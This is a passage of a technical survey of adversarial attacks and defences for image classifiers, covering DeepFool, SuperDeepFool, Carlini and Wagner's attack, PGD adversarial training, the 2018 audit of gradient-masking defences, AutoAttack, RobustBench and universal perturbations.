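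DeepFool's perturbations on GoogLeNet are much smaller than FGSM's, at 0.0019 against 0.047, but the comparison favors DeepFool, partly because it measures size in the ℓ2 norm. FGSM is designed for an ℓ∞ limit, so it changes every pixel by the full ε, including pixels that hardly affect the score. Changing those extra pixels doesn't increase the perturbation's ℓ∞ norm, but it increases the ℓ2 norm a lot.

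The second is the choice of ε. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used one value for all the pictures in a dataset, the smallest that made the network misclassify 90% of them. A picture that needed only a tenth of that value still received the full value, while DeepFool fitted the size to each picture. On LeNet for MNIST, the FGSM perturbation had, on average, the same norm as the digit image.

They also compared the attacks in ℓ∞, using DeepFool's ℓ∞ version on the four smaller networks. This deals with the first problem but not the second. In ℓ∞, FGSM's perturbations were 1.9 to 3 times as large as DeepFool's, compared with 3.5 to 5 times in ℓ2 on the same networks. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes the result simply as smaller perturbations at similar fooling ratios.

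### Training on perturbations of different sizes

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tested whether smaller adversarial examples make better training data. They trained each of the four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for five more epochs on perturbed training images only. They made these images once, at the start, with either DeepFool or FGSM. Then they used DeepFool to measure the robustness of the retrained networks.

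Fine-tuning on DeepFool's examples raised robustness by about 50% on the MNIST networks and about 40% on NIN, while fine-tuning on FGSM's examples sometimes lowered it. Accuracy on ordinary test images also rose with DeepFool's examples and fell with FGSM's.

| Network | Ordinary images | DeepFool examples | FGSM examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
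| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

The researchers suspected that the FGSM perturbations were too large. To check, they multiplied DeepFool's perturbations by 2 and by 3 before training, and robustness got worse as the multiplier rose. One of their figures, which shows a handwritten 1 that the network classifies as a 7 after a DeepFool perturbation, suggests why. As the perturbation grows, the digit starts to look like a 7, so training on the image with the label "1" teaches the network something false.

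This seems to contradict the 2014 result, in which FGSM training slightly improved accuracy, but the two experiments used different training images. Goodfellow and colleagues kept ordinary images in the mixture, while the DeepFool experiment used only perturbed images in the extra epochs. It shows that oversized perturbations can do harm in that setting, which doesn't mean that FGSM training is always harmful.

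In another test, the team retrained NIN on FGSM examples at a much lower learning rate and tracked its robustness with both attacks. FGSM exaggerated the improvement and missed a drop in robustness after the first epoch. A weak attack can therefore mislead researchers about whether a defence works. Gradient masking could also have inflated the 50% gain, which the team measured only with DeepFool.

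### Why DeepFool can miss the nearest boundary

Like the distances from L-BFGS, DeepFool's result is only an upper bound on the true distance. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call their method greedy and say that it may not find the minimum. It picks the best step from the current image without checking whether the whole path from the original is a good one.

Suppose the original picture is at (0, 0), and the closest boundary seems to be 3 units to the right. DeepFool moves there, but because the network isn't linear, the label doesn't change. From the new position, the closest boundary is 4 units up, so DeepFool moves to (3, 4) and the label changes. The perturbation has length 5. But if the boundary is the horizontal line at height 4, the original picture was only 4 units below it, and the step to the right was unnecessary.

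Moosavi-Dezfooli returned to this problem in *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023), which starts from two properties that the smallest perturbation must have. It ends exactly on the boundary, and it is perpendicular to the boundary at that point. DeepFool's perturbations often have neither property.

To test the first property, they shortened DeepFool's perturbations of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for a ResNet-18. Most images still fooled the network until the cut reached about 10%, whereas a slight cut should have restored the original labels if the perturbations ended on the boundary. For the second property, they measured the cosine of the angle between each perturbation and the gradient at its end point, where 1 means perpendicular to the boundary. The average was 0.89 on the small LeNet but only 0.14 on ResNet-18 and 0.21 on a larger network, WRN-28-10.

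They also proved that, for a two-class network, DeepFool reaches the boundary if the boundary is close enough and the gradient neither gets too small nor changes too quickly. The proof does not establish whether the point DeepFool reaches is the nearest one on the boundary.

For small networks, a computer can find the true smallest perturbation. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes a method based on Reluplex, a program that checks properties of neural networks. Reluplex turns the network's weights and a picture into a system of constraints, then checks whether any image within a given distance of the picture gets a different label. Researchers keep reducing the distance until the program proves that no such image exists.

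*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that Carlini and Wagner's 2016 optimisation attack often came within 6.6% to 13% of the true minimum. It also found that one defence increased that minimum by an average of 423% on the MNIST networks tested. This figure doesn't depend on the strength of any attack, so it is much better evidence than DeepFool could provide. But calculating the true minimum is too slow for large networks, so researchers have to rely on upper bounds for those networks and try to tighten them.

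### Attacks that find shorter perturbations

SuperDeepFool fixes the wasted movement by adding one step. It runs DeepFool until the label changes, computes the direction w perpendicular to the boundary at that point, and keeps only the part of the perturbation that lies along w:

r_new = (r·w / ‖w‖₂²) w

In the example above, r is (3, 4) and w is (0, 1), so the new perturbation is (0, 4), which is the shortest possible. A real boundary is curved, so the shortened perturbation may fall short of it or overshoot it. SuperDeepFool therefore repeats the cycle if the picture has gone back to its original label. Finally, it searches the line between the original and adversarial pictures for the point where the label changes.

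Other researchers replaced DeepFool's geometry with an adjustable limit on the perturbation's size. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) attack, which searches for the most confidently misclassified image within a limit ε. FMN reduces ε by a small factor if the current image fools the network and increases it if not, so ε approaches the distance to the decision boundary. The attack works with the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms and extends Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), an earlier ℓ2 attack. A later version, *HO-FMN* (2024), lets the user change the loss, the optimiser and the step-size rule, and tunes their settings.

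Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared these attacks on two ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet, one trained normally and one trained adversarially. They also included FAB, which borrows from DeepFool's geometry, and ALMA, which uses a method from constrained optimisation. The distances below are median ℓ2 norms, and "gradients" is the average number of gradient computations per picture.

| Attack | Distance, ordinary | Gradients | Distance, adversarially trained | Gradients |
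|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.31 | 23 | 1.36 | 34 |
| DDN | 0.17 | 1,000 | 1.10 | 1,000 |
| FMN | 0.10 | 1,000 | 0.82 | 1,000 |
| FAB | 0.10 | 900 | 0.81 | 900 |
| ALMA | 0.10 | 100 | 0.85 | 100 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 | 37 | 0.80 | 49 |

DeepFool's median perturbation was more than three times as large as SuperDeepFool's on the ordinary network and 1.7 times as large on the adversarially trained one. On an MNIST network built to resist attack, DeepFool's median was 5.31, about four times the 1.26 achieved by ALMA, the best attack. SuperDeepFool reached 1.37 on that network with 52 gradient computations, while ALMA used 1,000.

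DeepFool overestimates distances by a factor that varies between networks, so it can rank them incorrectly and can overstate or understate the difference between them. In the table, adversarial training multiplies the distance by about 4 when measured with DeepFool and by about 9 when measured with SuperDeepFool.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found the opposite error when they trained a ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small area. With max-pooling, DeepFool's median distance rose from 0.40 to 0.90, while SuperDeepFool's rose only from 0.16 to 0.21. By 2023, DeepFool was too imprecise for comparing networks, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had warned about FGSM in 2015.

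SuperDeepFool also gave better evidence for training on small perturbations than the 2015 experiment did, because the researchers tested the trained network with AutoAttack as well. They trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with SuperDeepFool examples and compared it with a published network trained on DDN examples. With an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, robust accuracy was 38.1% for the SuperDeepFool network and 29.6% for the DDN network. With an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, the two were nearly equal, at 68.1% and 67.5%.

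### Ranking the attacks

The people who develop an attack usually choose the networks, settings and competing attacks used to test it. To make comparisons fair, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same conditions in *AttackBench*. Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes through the network per picture, counting both forward passes (which compute the scores) and backward passes (which compute gradients).

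Their score is based on a curve showing the share of pictures a network still classifies correctly as the allowed perturbation grows. A stronger attack makes the curve fall sooner. Cinà and colleagues also build a best possible curve from the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks found for each picture. An attack scores 100% if its curve matches that one and 0% if it never succeeds within the range.

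For ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, DDN came first with 92.9%. Two implementations of DeepFool were among the five worst, with 40.6% and 32.3%, partly because DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes. The better one used only about 500 of the 2,000 passes allowed and finished in 21 seconds, compared with 278 for DDN.

In the 2015 comparison, FGSM had to use a single ε for the whole dataset, whereas AttackBench searches for the smallest ε that works on each picture. In its ℓ∞ tests, FGSM scored 62.9% and DeepFool 46.8%. These results don't overturn the 2015 figures, because the networks are different and four of the five have some kind of defence. But they suggest that much of DeepFool's original advantage in ℓ∞ came from fitting the size of the perturbation to each picture.

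Some of the differences between attacks came from how they were implemented in software. One strong ℓ1 attack scored 90.9% in its original code but about 26% in another library, which by default restarted the search five times and used up its allowed passes. Cinà and colleagues also found a bug that made one library's version of DeepFool crash on certain labels.

AttackBench ranked DDN first among ℓ2 attacks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but in the SuperDeepFool paper's results, shown in the table above, DDN did worse than FMN, FAB and ALMA. The two teams used different networks and budgets, so both results may be right. AttackBench did not test SuperDeepFool, so the evidence for its lead comes from its developers' own experiments.

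Researchers still use DeepFool in 2026. *QShield* (2026) recommends it for measuring a classifier's minimum vulnerability. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) uses it as the worst-case test for several defences, including adversarial training. This is risky because a large DeepFool distance could mean that the boundary is far away or that the search went wrong. A loose bound is enough for some other purposes. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) uses FGSM to get an upper limit on the distance to the boundary, because its method needs a fast attack.

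The more demanding evaluations now combine several attacks and keep the smallest distance any of them finds for each picture. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, chose from a pool of seven attacks that includes FMN, DDN and ALMA but neither DeepFool nor SuperDeepFool. They started with an empty set and repeatedly gave more passes to whichever attack improved the overall result most per pass. With 12,000 passes per picture, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 test networks in ℓ1, on 12 in ℓ2 and on 10 in ℓ∞. AutoAttack tests only one perturbation limit at a time, so they estimated its full curve from ten separate limits. The scores are measured against the best result from the same pool, which is only an upper bound on the true distance.

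The full curve can also change which defence looks best. A standard ranking compares networks at a single perturbation limit, such as an ℓ2 norm of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, but one network may lose accuracy slowly at first and then rapidly, while another declines steadily. When Scionis and colleagues varied the limit, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking.

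## 2016 to 2018: stronger attacks and broken defences

At the end of 2015, a defence called defensive distillation seemed to stop the known attacks. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues reported in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) that it cut an attack's success rate on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%. In 2016 Carlini and Wagner fooled distilled networks on every picture they tried. Many later defences also failed, and adversarial training was one of the few that survived.

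### How distillation hides the gradient

Distillation began as a way to train a small network to copy a larger one. The defensive version uses two networks of the same size and adds a constant T, called the temperature, to the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A high temperature evens out the probabilities. Logits of 5, 3 and 1 give probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at T = 1, but 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 at T = 100. The defender then proceeds as follows:

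1. Train a network, the teacher, at a high temperature.
2. Run the teacher on the training images at that temperature and record its probabilities. A handwritten 7 might get 80% for "7" and 20% for "1".
3. Train a second network, at the same temperature, to reproduce those probabilities instead of the original labels.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network as the classifier.

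To give confident answers at T = 100, the second network has to learn logits about 100 times as large as usual. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits summed to an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. Once the temperature is back at 1, the logits are no longer divided by 100, so the top class gets a probability of almost exactly 1. The other probabilities are so small that 32-bit arithmetic usually rounds both them and the gradient to zero.

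Papernot and colleagues had noticed that distillation shrank the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰, and they attributed the network's robustness to this. But dividing all the logits by 100 would restore the gradients without changing any labels, so the decision boundaries are in the same places whether or not the attacker can see a gradient.

L-BFGS and DeepFool failed on distilled networks because they had no gradient to follow. L-BFGS worked again when the attacker divided the logits by T. Papernot's team had tested the defence with their own attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which alters a few pixels at a time. JSMA failed for the same reason when it used probabilities. It also failed when it used logits, because it gives all logit changes equal weight. Raising a logit from −100 to −90 has no practical effect on the label, but it can stop JSMA from changing a useful pixel,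 and distillation makes such changes larger. FGSM still failed after the attacker divided the logits by T, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

### Carlini and Wagner's attack

Like the 2013 attack, Carlini and Wagner's looks for a small perturbation r that gives the picture a chosen label t. It minimises the size of the perturbation plus a constant c times a second term:

minimise ‖r‖₂² + c·f(x + r)

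They tried seven versions of f on MNIST and chose one that uses the logits Z directly:

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ )

The first part of f is the gap between the target's logit and the highest of the others. With κ = 0, f falls until the two logits are equal and then stays at zero, so the optimiser can then work on shrinking the perturbation. A positive κ makes the attack continue until the target's logit leads by κ. Carlini and Wagner found that high-confidence examples made this way on an ordinary network also fooled a distilled one, so this attack needs no gradients from the defended network.

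Logits work better than probabilities because they change more evenly as a picture becomes adversarial. When Carlini and Wagner moved pictures in a straight line from the original to the adversarial version, the target's logit rose almost steadily, so its probability stayed near zero for much of the distance and then rose sharply. An objective based on that probability needs an enormous c to change the picture at all, and near the boundary the same c makes the penalty on size negligible. For one such objective, the average c was about a million, and the attack still failed on 45% of pictures with a random target. The logit objective never failed, and its perturbations were about a fifth smaller than those from the cross-entropy loss, the usual choice until then.

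As in the 2013 attack, the attacker has to search for the right c. On MNIST, values below 0.1 rarely worked, while values above 1 made the perturbation larger than necessary. In their comparison of objectives, Carlini and Wagner used binary search to try 20 values of c per picture, running 10,000 optimisation steps for each value.

To keep pixels between 0 and 1, they replaced each pixel value with a function of a new variable w:

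xᵢ + rᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

Tanh lies between −1 and 1, so any w gives a valid pixel. A w of 0 gives 0.5, and a w of 2 gives 0.98. The attacker can then use an optimiser that doesn't support box constraints. Carlini and Wagner used Adam, a form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each variable. Afterwards they rounded the pixels to 8-bit values, and if rounding spoiled the attack, they changed individual values until it worked again.

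The ℓ0 version runs the ℓ2 attack repeatedly, because a count of changed pixels has no useful gradient. After each run, it estimates how much each pixel's change contributed and permanently restores the pixel that contributed least. It stops when the ℓ2 attack can no longer succeed with the remaining pixels.

The ℓ∞ norm causes a different problem. It depends only on the largest change, so when two pixels have nearly equal changes, the optimiser reduces one while the other grows, then swaps. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every change larger than a threshold τ:

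minimise c·f(x + r) + Σᵢ max(|rᵢ| − τ, 0)

The threshold starts at 1. Whenever all the changes fit under it, the attack lowers it by 10% and tries again.

The table compares average perturbation sizes. The ℓ2 rows use the easiest wrong label because DeepFool can't target a particular one. The other rows use a random target label. Success rates below 100% are in brackets.

| Norm | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
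|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | Carlini and Wagner | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| ℓ2 | DeepFool | 2.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| ℓ0 | Carlini and Wagner | 16 | 13 | 410 |
| ℓ0 | JSMA, better version | 45 | 58 | too slow to run |
| ℓ∞ | Carlini and Wagner | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| ℓ∞ | Multi-step FGSM | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.01 (99%) |
| ℓ∞ | FGSM | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |

DeepFool's perturbations were between 1.6 and 5 times as large as Carlini and Wagner's. Carlini and Wagner's method needed more computing time, since their ℓ2 attack typically took 10 to 100 times as long as earlier ones and they ran it against many wrong labels to find the easiest. In ℓ∞, their improvement over multi-step FGSM was small. For the easiest label on CIFAR-10, multi-step FGSM needed a perturbation of only 0.0078 and their attack needed 0.0092, although they write that their attacks are never worse than earlier ones.

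They also claim that changing the lowest bit of each pixel is enough to give an ImageNet picture any label. Their averages support this only for untargeted attacks, which needed a change of 0.004, or one 8-bit step. Attacks aimed at a random class needed 0.006 and those aimed at the least likely class needed 0.01, both more than one step.

All three versions of the attack succeeded on 100% of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 images against distilled networks. Distillation raised the average ℓ2 distance for a random target from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value, which slightly understates its effect on CIFAR-10, where the distance nearly doubled. Even so, a distance of 0.60 spread evenly over 3,072 values changes each by less than three grey levels.

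### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from the property they wanted a network to have and derived both an attack and a defence from it. They wrote training as a problem with an attack inside it:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + r, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and E for the average over pictures x with labels y. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the most damaging perturbation within the limit, and the defender solves the outer minimum by finding weights that keep the loss low under that perturbation. If the loss at the true maximum were close to zero for a picture, no allowed perturbation could change the label the classifier assigns to it.

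FGSM makes a one-step guess at the inner maximum. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many steps:

1. Start from a random point within the allowed distance of the picture.
2. Compute the gradient and move every pixel value by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the result back into the allowed region. With an ℓ∞ limit, this means moving any value that has gone too far to the nearest permitted one.
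4. Repeat the second and third steps a set number of times.

Suppose a pixel is 100 on the 0-to-255 scale, ε is 8 and the step is 2. The pixel can range from 92 to 108. If it starts at 105 and the gradient keeps pushing it up, it goes to 107 and then to 109, and the projection brings it back to 108. With an ℓ2 limit, the projection instead shortens the whole perturbation to the permitted length.

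PGD could get stuck at a weak perturbation when a much stronger one exists nearby. To see how often this happens, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The perturbations it found were far apart, often nearly at right angles to one another, but their losses were very similar. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss could exist, so their "guarantee" depends on PGD, which nobody has proved to be the strongest attack.

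"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (2017) trained networks by running the PGD attack on every batch and updating the weights using the perturbed images. This takes far more computation than ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, each update needed seven extra gradient computations, one for each attack step.

Network size also mattered. A boundary that separates two sets of points may still cut through the small boxes of allowed perturbations around them, so a robust classifier needs a more complicated boundary. The smallest MNIST networks could learn to classify ordinary digits, but when trained on PGD examples they gave every image the same label.

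The 2017 results, now of historical interest, were as follows.

| Test images | Accuracy on MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Strongest PGD attack tried | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD examples from a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

The CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 95.2% with ordinary training, so training it for robustness lowered its accuracy on unaltered pictures by about eight percentage points. Mądry and colleagues published their networks and challenged others to attack them. The networks withstood attacks better than most defences of the period, and a stronger standard test in 2020 lowered their robust accuracy only to 88.5% on MNIST and 44.04% on CIFAR-10.

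### The audit of 2018

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined the nine new defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker. The paper's new attacks defeated six of these seven completely and the other partly, within the perturbation limits set by each defence's developers.

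This is another case of gradient masking, which Athalye and colleagues call "obfuscated gradients" when the defence's design makes it unavoidable. They identified three causes and found a way around each.

Some defences process the picture with an operation that has no useful derivative, such as JPEG compression. The attacker can run the real operation when computing the network's output, then pretend during backpropagation that it left the picture unchanged. The approximation works because a defence that cleans up pictures has to return something close to what it received. Athalye and colleagues call this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), and it can also use other smooth functions in place of the operation. They used it against thermometer encoding, which turns a pixel value such as 0.66 into a row of ones and zeros, 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training,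 this defence had a claimed robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10. BPDA cut that to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training alone.

Other defences added randomness. One randomly resized each ImageNet picture and padded its edges before classifying it, so a perturbation tuned to one random choice failed on another. Its developers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and considered it computationally impossible to attack the full range of choices. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random choices, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT), and reduced the accuracy to zero.

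The remaining cause is a long chain of computation, which can make gradients shrink towards zero or become extremely large. PixelDefend uses an image generator to move each picture towards a more probable one before classifying it. Its claimed accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% when the attackers used BPDA to skip the chain. Defense-GAN, a similar defence for MNIST, was the only one they defeated just partly, with a success rate of 45%.

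The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not push their accuracy below the claimed level. One of them, by Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. Athalye and colleagues caution that training only on ℓ∞ perturbations gives limited protection against perturbations measured in other ways.

They also list symptoms that should make researchers suspicious of their own results:

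- A one-step attack does more damage than a multi-step one.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger perturbation limit doesn't help the attacker, or an attack with no limit fails on some pictures.

Thermometer encoding had shown one of these symptoms before the audit. Examples transferred from another network reduced its accuracy to 67%, although white-box attacks had supposedly reduced it only to 80%. The adversarially trained MNIST network of 2014 had a mild form of the same symptom.

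A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness, because a defence has to withstand every possible attack, including those nobody has invented yet. Athalye and colleagues recommend testing each finished defence with an adaptive attack, designed by someone who knows exactly how the defence works. They also reject limits on the attacker's computing time. A network that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second, if the attacks are equally successful.

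### AutoAttack and certificates

Adaptive attacks take time and skill, and researchers testing their own defences have little incentive to make them strong. Croce and Hein therefore built AutoAttack, a fixed test with no settings to tune (*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, 2020). They intended it as a minimum test for any new defence.

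They blamed some of PGD's failures on its fixed step size, so their version halves the step when progress stalls and restarts from the best point found so far. They blamed others on the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient vanishes when the logits are very large, as it does on distilled networks. Their alternative, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), avoids this:

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

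Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss stays the same.

AutoAttack runs this improved PGD with each of the two losses. It then runs FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation, and Square Attack, a black-box method that uses random search. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

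Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published defences. Accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one of them, and more than 10 points lower for 13. One MNIST network classified 98.86% of unaltered digits correctly and had a reported accuracy of 64.25% under attack, which AutoAttack reduced to zero. On a CIFAR-10 network, the DLR version of PGD also reduced accuracy to zero, but the cross-entropy version left it at 89.48%, so a researcher who ran only the cross-entropy version would have concluded that the network was extremely robust.

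Certified defences offer proof of robustness instead of a record of failed attacks. A certificate guarantees only that no perturbation of a particular picture within a stated norm and limit can change its label. Some methods calculate this guarantee from the network's weights. Randomised smoothing instead classifies many noisy copies of the picture, and its guarantee holds with a stated high probability. In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that certified defences could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 under large perturbations. On MNIST, however, the most robust network they tested had a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at ε = 0.3, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two.

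### Robust accuracy in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard launched in 2020, ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Developers could tailor a defence to that one test, so the organisers also welcome adaptive attacks from outsiders, as they explain in their paper *RobustBench*. AutoAttack remains the standard test in 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

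The table follows the CIFAR-10 ranking with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The final row comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of 186 networks on the leaderboard.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Highest-ranked in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Most robust in Bunzel's survey | 93.6% | 75.28% |

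Robust accuracy has risen by more than 30 percentage points since 2017, and clean accuracy has also risen. An attacker can still make the best network misclassify nearly a fifth of the test pictures it otherwise gets right.

Larger networks and more training data account for part of the progress. The leader in late 2020 was a large network trained with extra data. The same design trained without extra data had a robust accuracy of 57.14%, almost nine points lower, while a smaller network with extra data reached 62.76%. Data mattered more than size across these three leaderboard entries, but they were not a controlled experiment.

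Bunzel also measured how much accuracy the defended networks lose on ordinary pictures. He compared each network's clean accuracy with that of an ordinarily trained network of the same design. For about half of them, he could find no published figure for the exact design, so he used the figure for a similar one. The table gives averages for each ranking.

| Dataset and limit | Networks | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Loss of clean accuracy |
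|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 points |

Average robust accuracy is lower on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, even though the ImageNet limit is half as large as the main CIFAR-10 one. It has improved since 2020, when the only ImageNet network that Croce and Hein tested with this limit had a clean accuracy of 63.4% and a robust accuracy of 27.6%. The ten most robust ImageNet networks in Bunzel's survey have an average clean accuracy of 77.94%, 13 points below the best ordinary classifier he lists.

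None of the 98 networks in the main CIFAR-10 ranking is newer than 2024. Progress may have slowed since then, or researchers may have stopped submitting networks to a benchmark that uses such small images.

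## 2016 onwards: perturbations that work across images and networks

The attacks described so far generally compute a new perturbation for each picture, and most of them need the network's weights. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found single patterns that change a network's label for most photographs. That year, other researchers fooled networks without using their weights by developing the attack on a different network.

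### One perturbation for most images

A universal perturbation v has to meet two conditions:

‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ

P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − δ

The first condition limits the size of v to ξ. In the second, k(x) is the network's label for a natural image x, and 1 − δ is the required fooling rate, the share of images whose label must change. If δ = 0.2, v must change the label of at least 80% of natural images. As with DeepFool, a changed label counts even if the original one was wrong.

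To find v, the attacker collects a set of training images, starts with v = 0 and visits the images in turn:

1. Add v to the image. If the label changes, move on to the next image.
2. If the label stays the same, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra step that pushes the perturbed image over a decision boundary.
3. Add that step to v.
4. If v now exceeds the limit, project it back to the nearest point within the limit, as in PGD.

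A step that fools the network on one image can undo the effect on another, so the attacker makes several passes through the set of images and stops when the fooling rate is high enough. The algorithm doesn't look for the smallest universal perturbation, and many different ones exist. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the images and ran the algorithm again on GoogLeNet, they got patterns that looked similar but had a cosine similarity of at most 0.1.

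They computed v from 10,000 ImageNet training images and tested it on the 50,000 validation images. They limited v to either an ℓ2 norm of 2,000 or an ℓ∞ norm of 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, each about 4% of the corresponding norm of an average image. A perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour picture, changes each value by about 5 levels. The table gives the fooling rates. The VGG networks are convolutional networks from the same period as GoogLeNet.

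| Network | ℓ2 limit of 2,000 | ℓ∞ limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

These rates are within three percentage points of those on the images used to compute v, so the perturbations work almost as well on new images. Training on far fewer weakens the effect, but a perturbation computed from only 500 images (one for every two ImageNet classes) still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation set.

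Fooled images tend to end up with the same few labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from each class to the label that GoogLeNet gave most of its images after the attack. The arrows formed separate clusters, in which most arrows pointed to a single "dominant" label. The paper shows these labels in diagrams, but its text doesn't include their names or the number of images given each one. Because the algorithm doesn't target a particular label, the researchers suggested that the dominant labels occupy large regions of the image space.

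Training on universal perturbations helped only a little. The team computed ten of them for VGG-F, added one of the ten to each of about half the training images, and trained for five more epochs. A new universal perturbation then fooled the network on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%. After a second round the rate was 80.0%, and further rounds didn't improve on 76.2%.

### Shared directions near different images

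To test whether the decision boundaries near different photographs have related orientations, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared a universal perturbation with random ones on CaffeNet, all at an ℓ2 norm of 2,000. If the orientations were unrelated, the universal perturbation would do little better than random noise. It fooled the network on 85% of images, while random perturbations fooled it on only 10%. A perturbation computed for one randomly chosen image also did far worse than the universal one, as did the sum of the perturbations for all the training images.

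The paper also estimates that random noise would need a norm of roughly √d times the distance to the nearest boundary to change an image's label, where d is the number of pixel values. For most ImageNet pictures this is about 20,000, ten times the norm of the universal perturbation. This estimate implies that the nearest boundary is about 50 units away, so the universal perturbation is roughly 40 times as large as the smallest one that works for a single image.

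To look for shared directions, the researchers computed the smallest perturbation for each of many validation images, scaled each one to length 1 and made them the columns of a matrix. The smallest perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary it reaches, so each column gives the direction the boundary faces near one image. The singular values of the matrix measure how much of the columns' total variation lies along each of several perpendicular directions. For a linear classifier with two classes, all the columns would be parallel and only one singular value would be above zero. For random columns, the singular values fall slowly. CaffeNet's fell quickly, so relatively few directions account for much of the variation.

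They then took the 100 most important directions and found that a random combination of them with a norm of 2,000 changed the labels of nearly 38% of a separate set of images, compared with 10% for noise in the full space. The difference makes sense because a random vector with a norm of 2,000 in 150,528 dimensions typically has a component of only about 50 within any given set of 100 directions.

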